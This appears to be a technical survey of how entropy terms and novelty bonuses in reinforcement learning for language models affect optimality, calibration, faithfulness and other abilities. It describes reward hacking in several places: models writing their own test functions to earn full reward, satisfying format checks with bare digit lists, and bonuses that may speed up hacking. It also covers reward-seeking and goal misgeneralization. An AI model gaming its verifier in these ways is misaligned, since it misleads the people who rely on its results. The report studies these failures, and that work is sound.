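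*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that shaping can change the optimal policy when episodes end in states with arbitrary potentials, and that Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, solves this by setting the potential of every final state to zero. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the requirement more generally: the term left over from shaping must not depend on the agent's actions. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) applies the same fix to novelty bonuses, setting the potential to zero at the last step of an episode to restore the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

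Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning in methods that assign credit to individual steps, because the shaping rewards indicate earlier which steps were promising. Ordinary GRPO doesn't benefit, because it uses only the total reward for each rollout. If $\Phi$ is set to zero at the end, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every rollout on a prompt, and subtracting the group's mean removes this constant.

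### DIVER's invariance theorem

Hu and colleagues say that DIVER's bonus preserves the optimal policies in this way. They use the diversity $d$ of a partial response as its potential and set the diversity of the bare prompt to zero. The payments for a complete response $o$ of $T$ tokens then add up to

$$\gamma^T d(o)$$

which is the diversity of the finished response, apart from the discount. They present this as a convenience, because training never has to measure the diversity of unfinished text. Their theorem states that for any constant coefficient, a policy is optimal with the bonus if and only if it is optimal without it.

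The theorem does not hold for this bonus because the sum depends on the agent's actions, and the theorem requires it to be independent of them. Suppose two correct responses have diversities of 0.6 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 1$ and a coefficient of 0.1, their total rewards are 1.06 and 1.02. Both responses earn the same task reward, so always writing the second is optimal for the task, but it is not optimal once the bonus is added.

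The proof in the paper's appendix starts from the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the best value available afterwards. The proof subtracts $\lambda d(s)$ from the value at each state and shows that the new values satisfy the same equation with the bonus included. At the last token, this gives the finished response a remaining value of $-\lambda d(o)$, but its actual remaining value is zero because the episode is over. The two agree only if $d(o) = 0$, a condition the appendix omits. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Müller and Kudenko, states this condition, and the DIVER paper cites that work in support of its method.

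Without the condition, the argument would lead to a false conclusion. If the potential were 100 for every finished response that mentions bananas and zero for all other text, mentioning bananas would be worth more than any correct answer, yet the argument would still imply that the optimal policy had not changed.

A second problem is that a response's diversity depends on the rest of its group, so it is not a fixed property of the state. Suppose a model has two methods that always work and share no wording, and it always writes each one identically. If it uses the first method 90% of the time, the average textual diversity is 0.18. If it uses each half the time, the average is 0.50. The task reward is 1 in both cases, but the diversity bonus favors the even split. Later work extended the theorem to potentials that change over time, so a changing potential does not necessarily prevent the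 theorem from applying. The final potential must still be zero, however, and setting it to zero would leave DIVER with no bonus.

DIVER's reward still provides a weaker guarantee. With the gate, every correct response scores at least 1 and every wrong one scores 0, so if a model could choose its behavior on each prompt separately, the best policy would still always be correct. This guarantee comes from the gate, not from potentials. It doesn't restrict which correct responses the model learns to prefer, and changing that preference is the purpose of a diversity bonus. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* explicitly makes a similar trade, keeping nonzero final potentials and giving up the stronger guarantee in return for faster learning.

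### A separate model for exploration

Another option is to apply the bonus to a separate model from the one people will use. Punjwani and Goldblum do this with Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), which trains an explorer and a student from the same starting model. The explorer trains with DAPO and a gated novelty bonus. The student learns from a selection of the explorer's correct solutions and then trains with DAPO on correctness alone.

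A solution is kept only if it has the right final answer, ends within a token limit, contains no repetitive loops, and is the shortest such solution to its problem. The student trains on at most 500 solutions per round, making two supervised passes over them. This filter keeps most of the explorer's strange output from reaching the student, but it does not check whether the reasoning supports the answer. Punjwani and Goldblum found that the novelty bonus usually weakened the connection between reasoning and answer in the explorers.

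The full version trains three explorers in parallel and repeats the procedure for four rounds, each on new problems. The student from one round becomes the starting model for both roles in the next. The bonus is computed by random network distillation on the model's hidden states, and its coefficient falls from 0.75 in the first round to 0.25 in the last.

Punjwani and Goldblum gave ExpDis and DAPO 300 reinforcement learning updates each, with 64 rollouts per update. ExpDis uses 200 of its updates for explorers and 100 for students, however many explorers and rounds there are. In the full version, each explorer gets only 16 or 17 updates per round and the student gets 25. The 300 updates don't include supervised training. To check whether DAPO would match ExpDis with more training, they also ran it for 1,200 updates. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@64, averaged over five mathematics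 benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4% / 73.8% | 61.1% / 79.9% | 28.0% / 56.5% |
| DAPO | 45.6% / 74.6% | 62.6% / 81.1% | 29.6% / 60.1% |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3% / 76.2% | 63.6% / 82.8% | 30.9% / 62.4% |
| DAPO with the bonus added directly | 45.1% / 74.4% | 62.2% / 80.8% | 29.2% / 59.2% |
| ExpDis, one explorer and one round | 48.9% / 77.8% | 64.7% / 84.5% | 32.2% / 64.6% |
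| ExpDis, full version | 51.8% / 83.0% | 66.5% / 87.6% | 34.8% / 72.6% |

Even the simplest version of ExpDis beat the long DAPO run on all three models, so the extra computation from supervised training is unlikely to explain the gap by itself. The full version's gain in pass@64 was especially large. Adding the bonus directly to DAPO lowered mathematics scores by about half a point and hurt general abilities that the verifier does not test. However, that run used a single type of bonus at a constant weight. DIVER, ExTra and the perplexity bonus all improved accuracy in their own experiments, so direct bonuses don't always fail.

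Punjwani and Goldblum tested ExpDis on Qwen3-1.7B with parts of the method removed. On AIME 2024, DAPO scored 50.1% and one-round ExpDis scored 52.8%. Skipping either the filter or the student's reinforcement learning lowered the ExpDis score to 49.8%, so the method needs both. Keeping only one short solution per problem had a smaller effect. With three explorers, the average over the five benchmarks was 49.5% under this rule and 49.0% when the student received every correct solution.

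The type of bonus made only a modest difference. Replacing random network distillation with an elliptical bonus lowered the average from 48.9% to 48.1%, and a bonus for distance from recent correct solutions gave 47.4%, about the same as the long DAPO run. Lowering the coefficient each round worked better than keeping it at 0.5. With the total number of updates fixed, gains leveled off at about three explorers and four rounds.

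Too much exploration can still hurt the student, even with the separation. Raising the coefficient from 0.5 to 2 increased the explorer's number of different final answers per AIME 2024 problem from 12.6 to 23.6, but reduced the student's from 9.9 to 7.9, below the starting model's 8.9. Accuracy was best at a coefficient of about 0.5. The student is trained on only one solution per problem, so the variety it learns must come mostly from differences between problems.

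The ablation tables don't include a run with the same stages but no bonus for the explorer. Selecting a model's own correct solutions, training on them and then resuming reinforcement learning is an established technique, and DeepSeek used a version of it for DeepSeek-R1. The student's reinforcement learning also used one fifth of DAPO's learning rate. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the procedure and its settings instead of from novelty. A developer considering ExpDis should first run it with the explorer's bonus set to zero. If that works nearly as well, the bonus is an unnecessary risk.

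## What the added terms change besides task success

An entropy term or novelty bonus can change a model's confidence, its abilities on other tasks and the way it writes. A verifier that checks answers measures none of these changes. Comparing the trained model with the starting model shows the total change a user would notice, but some of that change may come from training on correctness, which has side effects of its own. A second comparison, with a run that differs only in the added term, shows what the term contributed. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2025) still described the effect of entropy terms on the quality of generated text as an open question, and few experiments since then have included both comparisons.

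### Confidence

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one gives no calibration signal, because it doesn't depend on how confident the model was. This reward also encourages guessing, since a wrong guess scores no lower than admitting ignorance.

When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with plain GRPO, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as calibration error over only the cases where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

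Jin and colleagues tested how an entropy term affects the probabilities a model assigns to correct and wrong responses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative value rewards low entropy, and compared the average log-probability per token of correct and wrong responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher probabilities than wrong ones. Plain GRPO, with a coefficient of 0, raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. A coefficient of −0.001 made both changes larger. The positive coefficients made them smaller, and 0.002 had more effect than 0.001.

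This comparison isolates the entropy term well, but part of the result follows from the definition of entropy. The average log-probability of sampled tokens is roughly the negative of token entropy, so rewarding entropy lowers that average even if the model's confidence is no better at separating correct responses from wrong ones. The gap in average log-probability between correct and wrong responses is more informative, because a uniform loss of confidence would leave it unchanged. Jin and colleagues show these results as distributions and don't calculate a calibration error. Token entropy can also be high because the wording varies, even when the final answer is the same every time.

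More randomness doesn't always improve calibration. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on only the correct or only the wrong responses, with and without a KL penalty. The starting model's figures were 41%, 49% and 0.10.

| Responses used | KL penalty | MATH | TruthfulQA | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | No | 50% | 38% | 0.19 |
| Correct only | Yes | 45% | 47% | 0.14 |
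| Wrong only | No | 29% | 31% | 0.24 |
| Wrong only | Yes | 40% | 42% | 0.17 |

Li and colleagues compared two pairs of runs that differed only in the KL penalty, and the penalty improved calibration both times. Calibration was worst when they trained only on wrong responses without the penalty, which made the model underconfident even in its correct answers. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of training produced the highest entropy of any run. An entropy term that is too strong could plausibly also make a model underconfident, although Li and colleagues didn't measure entropy or test such a term.

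A developer who needs calibrated answers can reward calibration directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes RLCR, a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues in which the model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$c - (q-c)^2$$

If the model has a 30% chance of being right, its average penalty is 0.21 when it states a confidence of 0.3 and 0.67 when it states 0.98. Stating the true probability gives the lowest average penalty.

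On AIME 2024, Ma and colleagues found that RLCR and another calibration method, CCGSPG, reduced overconfidence but had lower accuracy than GRPO. They attribute this to a conflict between accuracy and calibration, and offer a proof that, for an overconfident model, the gradient that raises accuracy opposes the one that lowers calibration error. But the proof treats accuracy as fixed when it differentiates the calibration error. In their model, each response has a fixed confidence score between 0 and 1. If training moves one percentage point of probability from wrong responses to correct ones, accuracy rises by one point and average confidence rises by at most one point, so the model cannot become more overconfident. The conflict therefore disappears once accuracy is allowed to change, and the lower accuracy in the experiments needs another explanation.

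The proposed remedy, DCPO, doesn't depend on the proof. The model writes its confidence after the solution, and separate rewards train the two parts. The confidence reward uses both the group's pass rate and the individual response's result, which makes it less noisy. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's calibration error fell from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy about equal to GRPO's.

### Abilities outside the trained task

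Punjwani and Goldblum found that adding a novelty bonus directly to DAPO lowered performance outside mathematics to below the starting model's. They tested general knowledge with MMLU-Pro, MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond, logical reasoning with ZebraLogic, and instruction following with IF-Eval. They describe the drops as modest and speculate that longer runs would cause larger ones.

The comparison with the starting model doesn't isolate the bonus's effect, because it includes any damage from DAPO itself. Punjwani and Goldblum isolate that effect in mathematics by comparing DAPO with and without the bonus. They trained with bonus coefficients from 0.25 to 2, using three random seeds, and average accuracy was lower with the bonus. They argue that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high mathematics reward, so training on that reward wouldn't reveal or repair such losses. Their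 runs also had no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

Jin and colleagues made both comparisons in their tests on programming and instruction following. The table adds the starting model and pass@64 to the trained models' average accuracies from earlier sections. Each cell lists average accuracy first, then pass@64. Each trained model received four updates per batch.

| Model | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Instruction following (IF-Eval) |
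|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.6% / 30.2% | 22.7% / 80.5% |
| GRPO | 12.4% / 34.6% | 29.8% / 70.4% |
| Entropy term, target of 0.37 | 6.3% / 32.4% | 29.7% / 69.8% |
| Upper clipping limit of 1.28 | 5.9% / 32.4% | 31.4% / 66.2% |
| Advantage reweighting | 4.9% / 32.0% | 33.1% / 60.9% |

Mathematics training improved programming as a side effect, and the entropy term removed about 70% of that improvement. None of the trained models became worse at programming than the starting model, so a developer who compared them only with that model would not notice the reduction.

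Plain GRPO lowered pass@64 on instruction following by ten points, and adding the entropy term didn't recover any of the loss. The higher clipping limit and advantage reweighting lowered it further, even though these runs ended with much more entropy than plain GRPO. Keeping token entropy high on mathematics problems therefore didn't maintain the range of instructions the model could follow.

### Whether the reasoning supports the answer

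A verifier that checks only the final answer can accept a response whose reasoning leads to a different answer. Punjwani and Goldblum define faithfulness as how well the reasoning supports the answer. Faithfulness usually declined in their explorer models, which trained with the novelty bonus, though the decline was mild by the fourth and last round.

The later rounds used a weaker bonus and started from a better model, so the experiment doesn't show which of these made the decline smaller. It also had no explorer without a bonus for comparison, so ordinary reinforcement learning could account for some of the effect. The result is an average over three models, so it is less likely to come from a quirk of one model.

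A bonus restricted to correct answers could cause this kind of decline. The verifier accepts a response that ends with the right number, even if it contains a passage unrelated to the solution. That passage changes the average hidden state, which can raise the novelty score. Punjwani and Goldblum did not test this explanation.

Some of the variety that the bonus produced was of little use. Adding the bonus directly to DAPO on Qwen3-1.7B raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 30.8% to 34.2%, and the average number of different final answers to an AIME 2024 problem from 8.5 to 9.4. The runs differed only in the bonus, so the bonus caused these increases. Each problem has only one correct answer, so nearly all of the additional answers were wrong.

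### Style and length of the reasoning

Maniparambil and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a bonus can change how a model reasons, because their puzzle-training runs with and without the frozen-reference bonus used the same data, algorithm and number of steps. The bonus partly reversed the loss of tentative hypotheses and abandoned approaches described earlier. On difficult mathematics problems, the model trained with the bonus proposed hypotheses about 60% as often as it had before reinforcement learning, and it abandoned approaches as often as it had before.

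The bonus scores each response on only its 100 most surprising tokens. Responses could reach 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so the average over all tokens barely differed between responses. Maniparambil and colleagues compare each score with those of other correct responses to the same puzzle. This comparison raises or lowers the reward by at most 0.2, so an unusually predictable correct response loses reward.

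This had a cost on the puzzles themselves. The table shows accuracy with one attempt:

| Puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 28.0% | 79.5% | 46.0% |
| Pattern | 34.3% | 53.5% | 66.7% |
| Undead | 22.5% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Galaxies | 45.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

Without the bonus, the checkpoint that did best on puzzles, the trained task, averaged 63.8% accuracy on them. With the bonus, the best puzzle checkpoint averaged 58.4%, and the checkpoint that did best in mathematics averaged 56.8%. The bonus therefore lowered accuracy on the trained task, but it improved pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, which the reward did not measure.

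It is less clear whether the restored habits caused the improvement in mathematics. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other model didn't, and failed on 9 that the other model solved. Maniparambil and colleagues looked for sequences of steps in which the model recovers from a failed approach. On the 16 problems, these sequences appeared in 3 of the 24 successful attempts and 8 of the 488 failed ones. They were about eight times as common in successful attempts, but the other 21 successes contained none.

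Without the bonus, the model spent more of its reasoning on long, uninterrupted stretches of calculation and checking. The longest such stretch in a response averaged 3.2 steps before reinforcement learning and 6.6 afterwards. The bonus made these stretches modestly shorter. A developer could see that as a benefit or a drawback, depending on whether the first approach to a problem usually works.

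Bonuses can also lengthen responses, as DIVER's did when it rewarded wrong responses too. There is much less controlled evidence on language mixing and readability. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese without any novelty bonus, so if a model trained with a bonus mixes languages, that doesn't show the bonus caused it. A bonus based on hidden states or surprise could still reward switching languages, because a switch changes both. Testing this would require matched runs, a count of language switches, and readers who rate the responses without knowing which run produced them.

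### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose, for example by altering the tests meant to check a program. Exploration could make hacking more common by helping the model find loopholes. Restricting a bonus to correct responses does not protect against this, because the verifier marks a successful hack as correct.

A novelty bonus may give the first hack a higher reward than an ordinary solution because the hack is unusual. Suppose a group of eight responses contains four ordinary correct solutions, one hack and three failures, and only the hack receives a novelty bonus, of 0.5. GRPO then gives the hack an advantage of +1.46 and each ordinary solution +0.56. Without the bonus, all five would receive +0.77.

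Research on sampling shows that more exploration can make reward hacking start earlier, although it doesn't test a bonus. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems with a loophole. The prompt mentioned a function that would run the tests but didn't show it, and the model could earn full reward by writing its own version that passed. Sampling 32 or 64 rollouts per prompt instead of 16 could bring forward the onset of hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts hacked.

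Deng and colleagues think more samples make it easier to find a rare hack, which training then reinforces. If a hack appears in one rollout out of 500, a group of 16 has a 3% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 12% chance. A novelty bonus might accelerate hacking by making rare behavior more common, but they did not test this. They varied only the number of rollouts and other training settings.

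Their results also show that testing a bonus would take many runs. Using five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of hacking in five other runs of the same recipe gave an average error of about 24%. A single run with a bonus and one without could easily differ that much by chance. Hacking also began earlier when the easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. The starting model's rate of hacking wasn't enough to predict the onset.

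*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a direct test of an entropy term on language models trained in versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small environments in which an agent can earn reward without doing what the designer intended. The term was one of several attempts to fix failures of exploration. With lower coefficients, the results were indistinguishable from the main runs. With a coefficient of 0.1, the model produced incoherent text and its reward fluctuated at large negative values. In this setting, the term did not fix the failures or visibly change the amount of hacking before it made the output incoherent. This is little evidence about novelty bonuses, which can reward a particular hack much more directly.

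### Rewarding certainty

Some developers reward low entropy instead of high, which is called entropy minimization. It can raise accuracy without a verifier if the model's most common answer is usually correct. Hu and colleagues argue that it is numerically better behaved than rewarding high entropy, because it pushes negligible probabilities toward zero instead of raising them across the whole vocabulary.

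Stable training can still produce a badly calibrated model. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On a second question, it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%. If entropy minimization makes it always give its more common answer to each question, accuracy is still 50%, but confidence rises from 60% to 100%, so the calibration error of its most common answers increases from 0.1 to 0.5.

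The model trained in Jin and colleagues' run with a coefficient of −0.001 changed in the same direction, showing the strongest overconfidence in the series. The run also included a correctness reward, but this did not prevent the change.

Removing the verifier adds the risk that training fails altogether. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied rewards computed from the model's own probabilities, including one for low token entropy. Training with the low-entropy reward collapsed even with a KL penalty, and making three passes over each batch instead of one made the problem substantially worse. Training with 16 rollouts per prompt failed in a different way than training with 8 or 12, so a developer who watches for only one type of failure could miss the other.

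Rewarding confident language is different from rewarding low entropy. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. Agreement earned a reward of 1, and words expressing certainty earned up to 0.5 more. Sahoo then measured calibration using the probabilities the model gave to the options in 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Calibration error rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.38$).

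The two rewards were always used together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reward for confident wording. The model's existing behavior also worked against the training to some extent, since before training it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The test might also have missed the most likely effect, because a model can learn to sound certain while its probabilities for the answer options barely change.

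### Rewarding likely responses

A developer can also reward a response for being probable under a reference model, the reverse of the surprise bonus that Maniparambil and colleagues used. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* because the programs that score instruction following can check, for example, whether a response contains exactly five numbers, but cannot easily check whether it answers the question. In one of their examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro met the five-number requirement with little more than a list of digits.

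They therefore added a bonus for responses that the starting model would consider likely if it saw the request without the formatting requirement. For a response of $T$ tokens, the bonus was

$$0.1\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\right)$$

where $q$ is the request alone. Responses received the bonus only if they met at least one requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the answers from 1 to 10. The last three rows show a version with limits on likelihood, called CALIF.

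| Qwen3-1.7B | Requirements met | Quality | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| With the likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |

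Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 with the likelihood bonus and to 2.16 in the matched run without it, so the bonus accounts for only about 0.25 points of the loss. It affected length much more. The verifier reward alone shortened the average response to 152 tokens, while adding the bonus lengthened it to 1,677.

The model had learned to repeat itself. Only 17.7% of its two-token sequences were distinct, down from 71.3% before training. Repetition is easy to predict, so it raises the average log-probability. For example, if 485 tokens average −1.50 and the model adds 1,192 repetitive tokens that average −0.35, the overall average rises to −0.68.

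The bonus can cause such a change even though it is small, worth about 0.05 at an average log-probability of −0.68 and 0.02 at −1.50. When all responses in a group meet the same share of the requirements, only the bonus separates their rewards, so after GRPO's normalization it determines the whole update. Dividing by length doesn't remove the incentive to add tokens, because the added tokens are more predictable than the original answer and so raise the average.

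CALIF replaces the continuous bonus with a fixed one for responses within a range of likelihoods. To set the range, Yoon and colleagues sample two responses from the starting model, one with the formatting requirement and one without it, and measure how likely each is given the request alone. Usually, the first response sets the lower limit and the second sets the upper limit. A response within the range that meets at least one requirement earns an extra 0.1. A response below the range keeps only the verifier reward, and one above the range receives a total reward of zero.

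Both limits are necessary. Without the upper limit, responses became longer and quality fell to 3.51. Without the lower limit, the model again produced short responses that met the requirements but answered poorly. With both limits, quality stayed at its starting level, although the model met fewer requirements than when trained on the verifier reward alone. Across five configurations of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, average quality was 4.51 before training, 2.96 with the verifier reward alone and 4.59 with CALIF.

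Yoon and colleagues also tried to preserve quality with a stronger KL penalty instead. For Qwen3-1.7B, a coefficient of 0.05 kept quality at 3.98, but the share of requirements met rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

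## Checking whether a bonus has become an unintended goal

A bonus changes what a model does on the training task. The change may persist in situations where there is no bonus, and the model may even come to pursue novelty for its own sake. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* defines a motivation as a pattern that favors actions the model expects to lead to some outcome. A motivation can be as small as closing every bracket, and it doesn't imply a long-term plan. In this sense, an unintended goal is a motivation the developer did not want.

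### The case for concern

Training maximizes the sum of the task reward and the bonus, and the policy that is best for this sum can differ from the one that is best for the task. The verifier checks only a small part of the model's behavior, so it may not correct the difference, and habits learned under the bonus can remain after the bonus is gone.

The first premise is true by construction for any term added to the reward, unless the bonus cancels out over a rollout, as it does in potential-based shaping when the final potential is zero. Older experiments show that the policy that maximizes the task reward plus a bonus can be far from one that does the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving toward a goal and learned to ride in small circles. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball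 learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

Even a small extra reward can become an unintended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves this for an environment with three states. In an example with numbers chosen for this report, a cycle has 98 waiting steps with no reward, one preparatory step with a reward of −1 and one final step with a reward of 100. The average reward is 0.99 per step. If the designer raises the reward for the preparatory step to +5 to encourage it, repeating the full cycle earns an average of 1.05 per step, but staying in the preparatory state forever earns 5 per step. Under the original reward, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

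A novelty bonus also rewards a means as if it were the goal. The example only works if the agent can stay in one state, so it applies more to agents in long episodes than to a model that writes one answer and stops.

A bonus can still become an unintended goal when developers gate or anneal it. Gating, which gives the bonus only to correct answers, helps less when the model cannot adjust its behavior separately on every prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the bonus coefficient is 0.1. A policy that is correct 90% of the time and earns an average bonus of 0.1 on correct answers has a total reward of 0.909. One that is correct 86% of the time with an average bonus of 0.6 scores 0.912, so training favors the less accurate policy. Annealing, as noted earlier, leaves in place habits that don't lower task reward.

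Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove the claim about the verifier in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. They compare a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some accepted responses are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the complete training record has the same distribution, and no program that reads only this record can distinguish the two cases. The proof doesn't apply when a developer checks responses independently. Such checks have so far found mostly modest damage from novelty bonuses.

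Some evidence suggests that a model's training history stays in its weights. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), two copies of a model received the same rewards during a game, but only one copy's rewards depended on its answers. Both copies then learned a new task, carrying over only their weights from the game, and the copy whose answers had mattered learned faster. The experiment didn't test whether either copy kept pursuing the old reward, so it is stronger evidence for lasting effects of training than for lasting goals.

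### Does a policy seek what training rewarded?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO generally won't produce agents whose main goal is reward. For example, when a robot earns reward for putting trash away, the update strengthens whatever computations led it to recognize and pick up the trash. If those computations didn't include thinking about reward, the update doesn't strengthen such thinking.

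Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, rewarding the agent for reaching the goal also favors reaching red objects. Likewise, if unusual responses in training also tend to be long, a novelty bonus also favors length.

This makes a model less likely to deliberately try to earn a bonus. But a model can learn a habit from a bonus without knowing the bonus exists, and Turner's account of training predicts such habits.

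In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano objects that a model with a sophisticated understanding of the world will do better by choosing actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should tend to select for reward-seeking. Steve Byrnes replies that an agent may come to want task completion first if reward and task completion coincide in its early examples. Lukas Finnveden finds this less plausible when the two always differ slightly.

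A bonus creates the condition Finnveden describes, because two correct responses to the same prompt now usually earn different rewards. However, most novelty and diversity bonuses depend on other rollouts or on counts that the model can't see, so the model would struggle to predict which response will earn more. It could earn much of the bonus without any prediction through a simple habit, such as using rare notation.

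*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap in the grader's favor is 40 percentage points.

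This gap tended to grow across checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model with reinforcement learning but without safety training. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively small. The method also found a gap of 86 points in a model that other researchers had trained to reward hack, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, but the runs did not test a novelty bonus.

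*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this method, suggests using it to study other dispositions. A developer could teach one copy of the model that graders reward unusual solutions and the other that they reward standard ones. If each copy chooses the kind of solution it was taught graders reward, the model seeks approval. If both copies choose unusual solutions, the model prefers novelty regardless of what it believes graders reward.

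### Habit, disposition or damage

A model that behaves oddly after training with a bonus may have kept a specific habit, developed a tendency to seek novelty in new settings, or become less capable in general. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that an agent that better predicts the results of its actions makes fewer incompetent mistakes but may also pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

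In one example, an agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Training had more boxes than keys. When the test had more keys than boxes, the agent competently collected many keys it could not use.

To attribute a failure to an unintended goal, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) requires evidence that the model could have pursued the intended one. An agent that opens a forbidden file may be bad at following restrictions. The developer can check this by forbidding a file the agent has already read. If the agent leaves that file alone but opens an unread one under the same restriction, novelty is the more likely cause.

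*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows how changing the setting can distinguish a policy that pursues a goal from one that doesn't. In a grid world, one policy walked to the wrong position when the researchers moved the goal. Another got stuck when they moved the starting point, as a policy would if it had only memorized a route. A statistical test classified the first policy as pursuing a goal and the second as not.

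Real cases are less clear. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the empirical evidence for goal misgeneralization weak and noted that a wrong goal often causes failures that look like incompetence.

A developer needs to test a model in several unfamiliar settings to tell a habit from a general disposition. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on coding tasks with loopholes. Hacking rose sharply in tests similar to the training tasks and much less in others. They reasoned that a general drive for reward would have raised hacking fairly evenly wherever a test allowed it, so the results suggest that the models had learned a set of tricks.

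Curiosity may be similarly narrow. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in agents' working environments and recorded whether each agent saw the solution and whether it used it. A model fine-tuned on terminal tasks saw the solution in 80% of terminal runs and used it in 50%. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, it saw the solution in 91% of runs but used it in only 6%. The training included no novelty bonus, so the result doesn't show what a bonus would do, but it gives little reason to expect that curiosity learned in one setting will appear everywhere.

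| Outcome | Settings unlike training | When the novel option is useless or forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting habit | The behavior mostly disappears | The model chooses it mainly where the situation resembles training |
| Disposition to seek novelty | The behavior appears in new forms | The model competently chooses it over familiar alternatives |
| General damage | Performance falls | The model makes more errors, with no preference for the novel option |

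### An audit, in order

The developer should first log the task reward and the bonus separately, then compute the advantages with and without the bonus to see how much of the update comes from the bonus. Suppose 40% of groups contain four correct responses with bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the other groups contain two correct and two wrong responses with no bonus. If the developer adds the bonuses before normalization, they account for about 37% of the total size of the advantages, even though they average only 0.015 in the groups that receive them.

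Errors that the verifier accepts don't show up in these logs, so someone also has to check a random sample of accepted responses. If 2% are wrong, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one wrong response.

The next step is to train runs with the coefficient at zero, at its intended positive value and at the negative of that value. The runs should share the same starting model, data and other settings, with several random seeds for each coefficient. A behavior that increases with the positive coefficient and decreases with the negative one probably depends on novelty. If both signs make the model worse, the cause is more likely to be the disturbance from an extra reward. The design in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* suggests another control, which is to shuffle the same bonuses among the correct responses in each group.

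The developer should compare these runs at equal task accuracy as well as at equal numbers of steps. Otherwise, their behavior may differ only because one run has learned more of the task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a search agent an extra reward of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other rollout in the batch had retrieved. The run without the bonus expanded the agent's abilities more, but a memory conflict had stopped the bonus run at step 700 of 1,000, so the bonus may not explain the difference.

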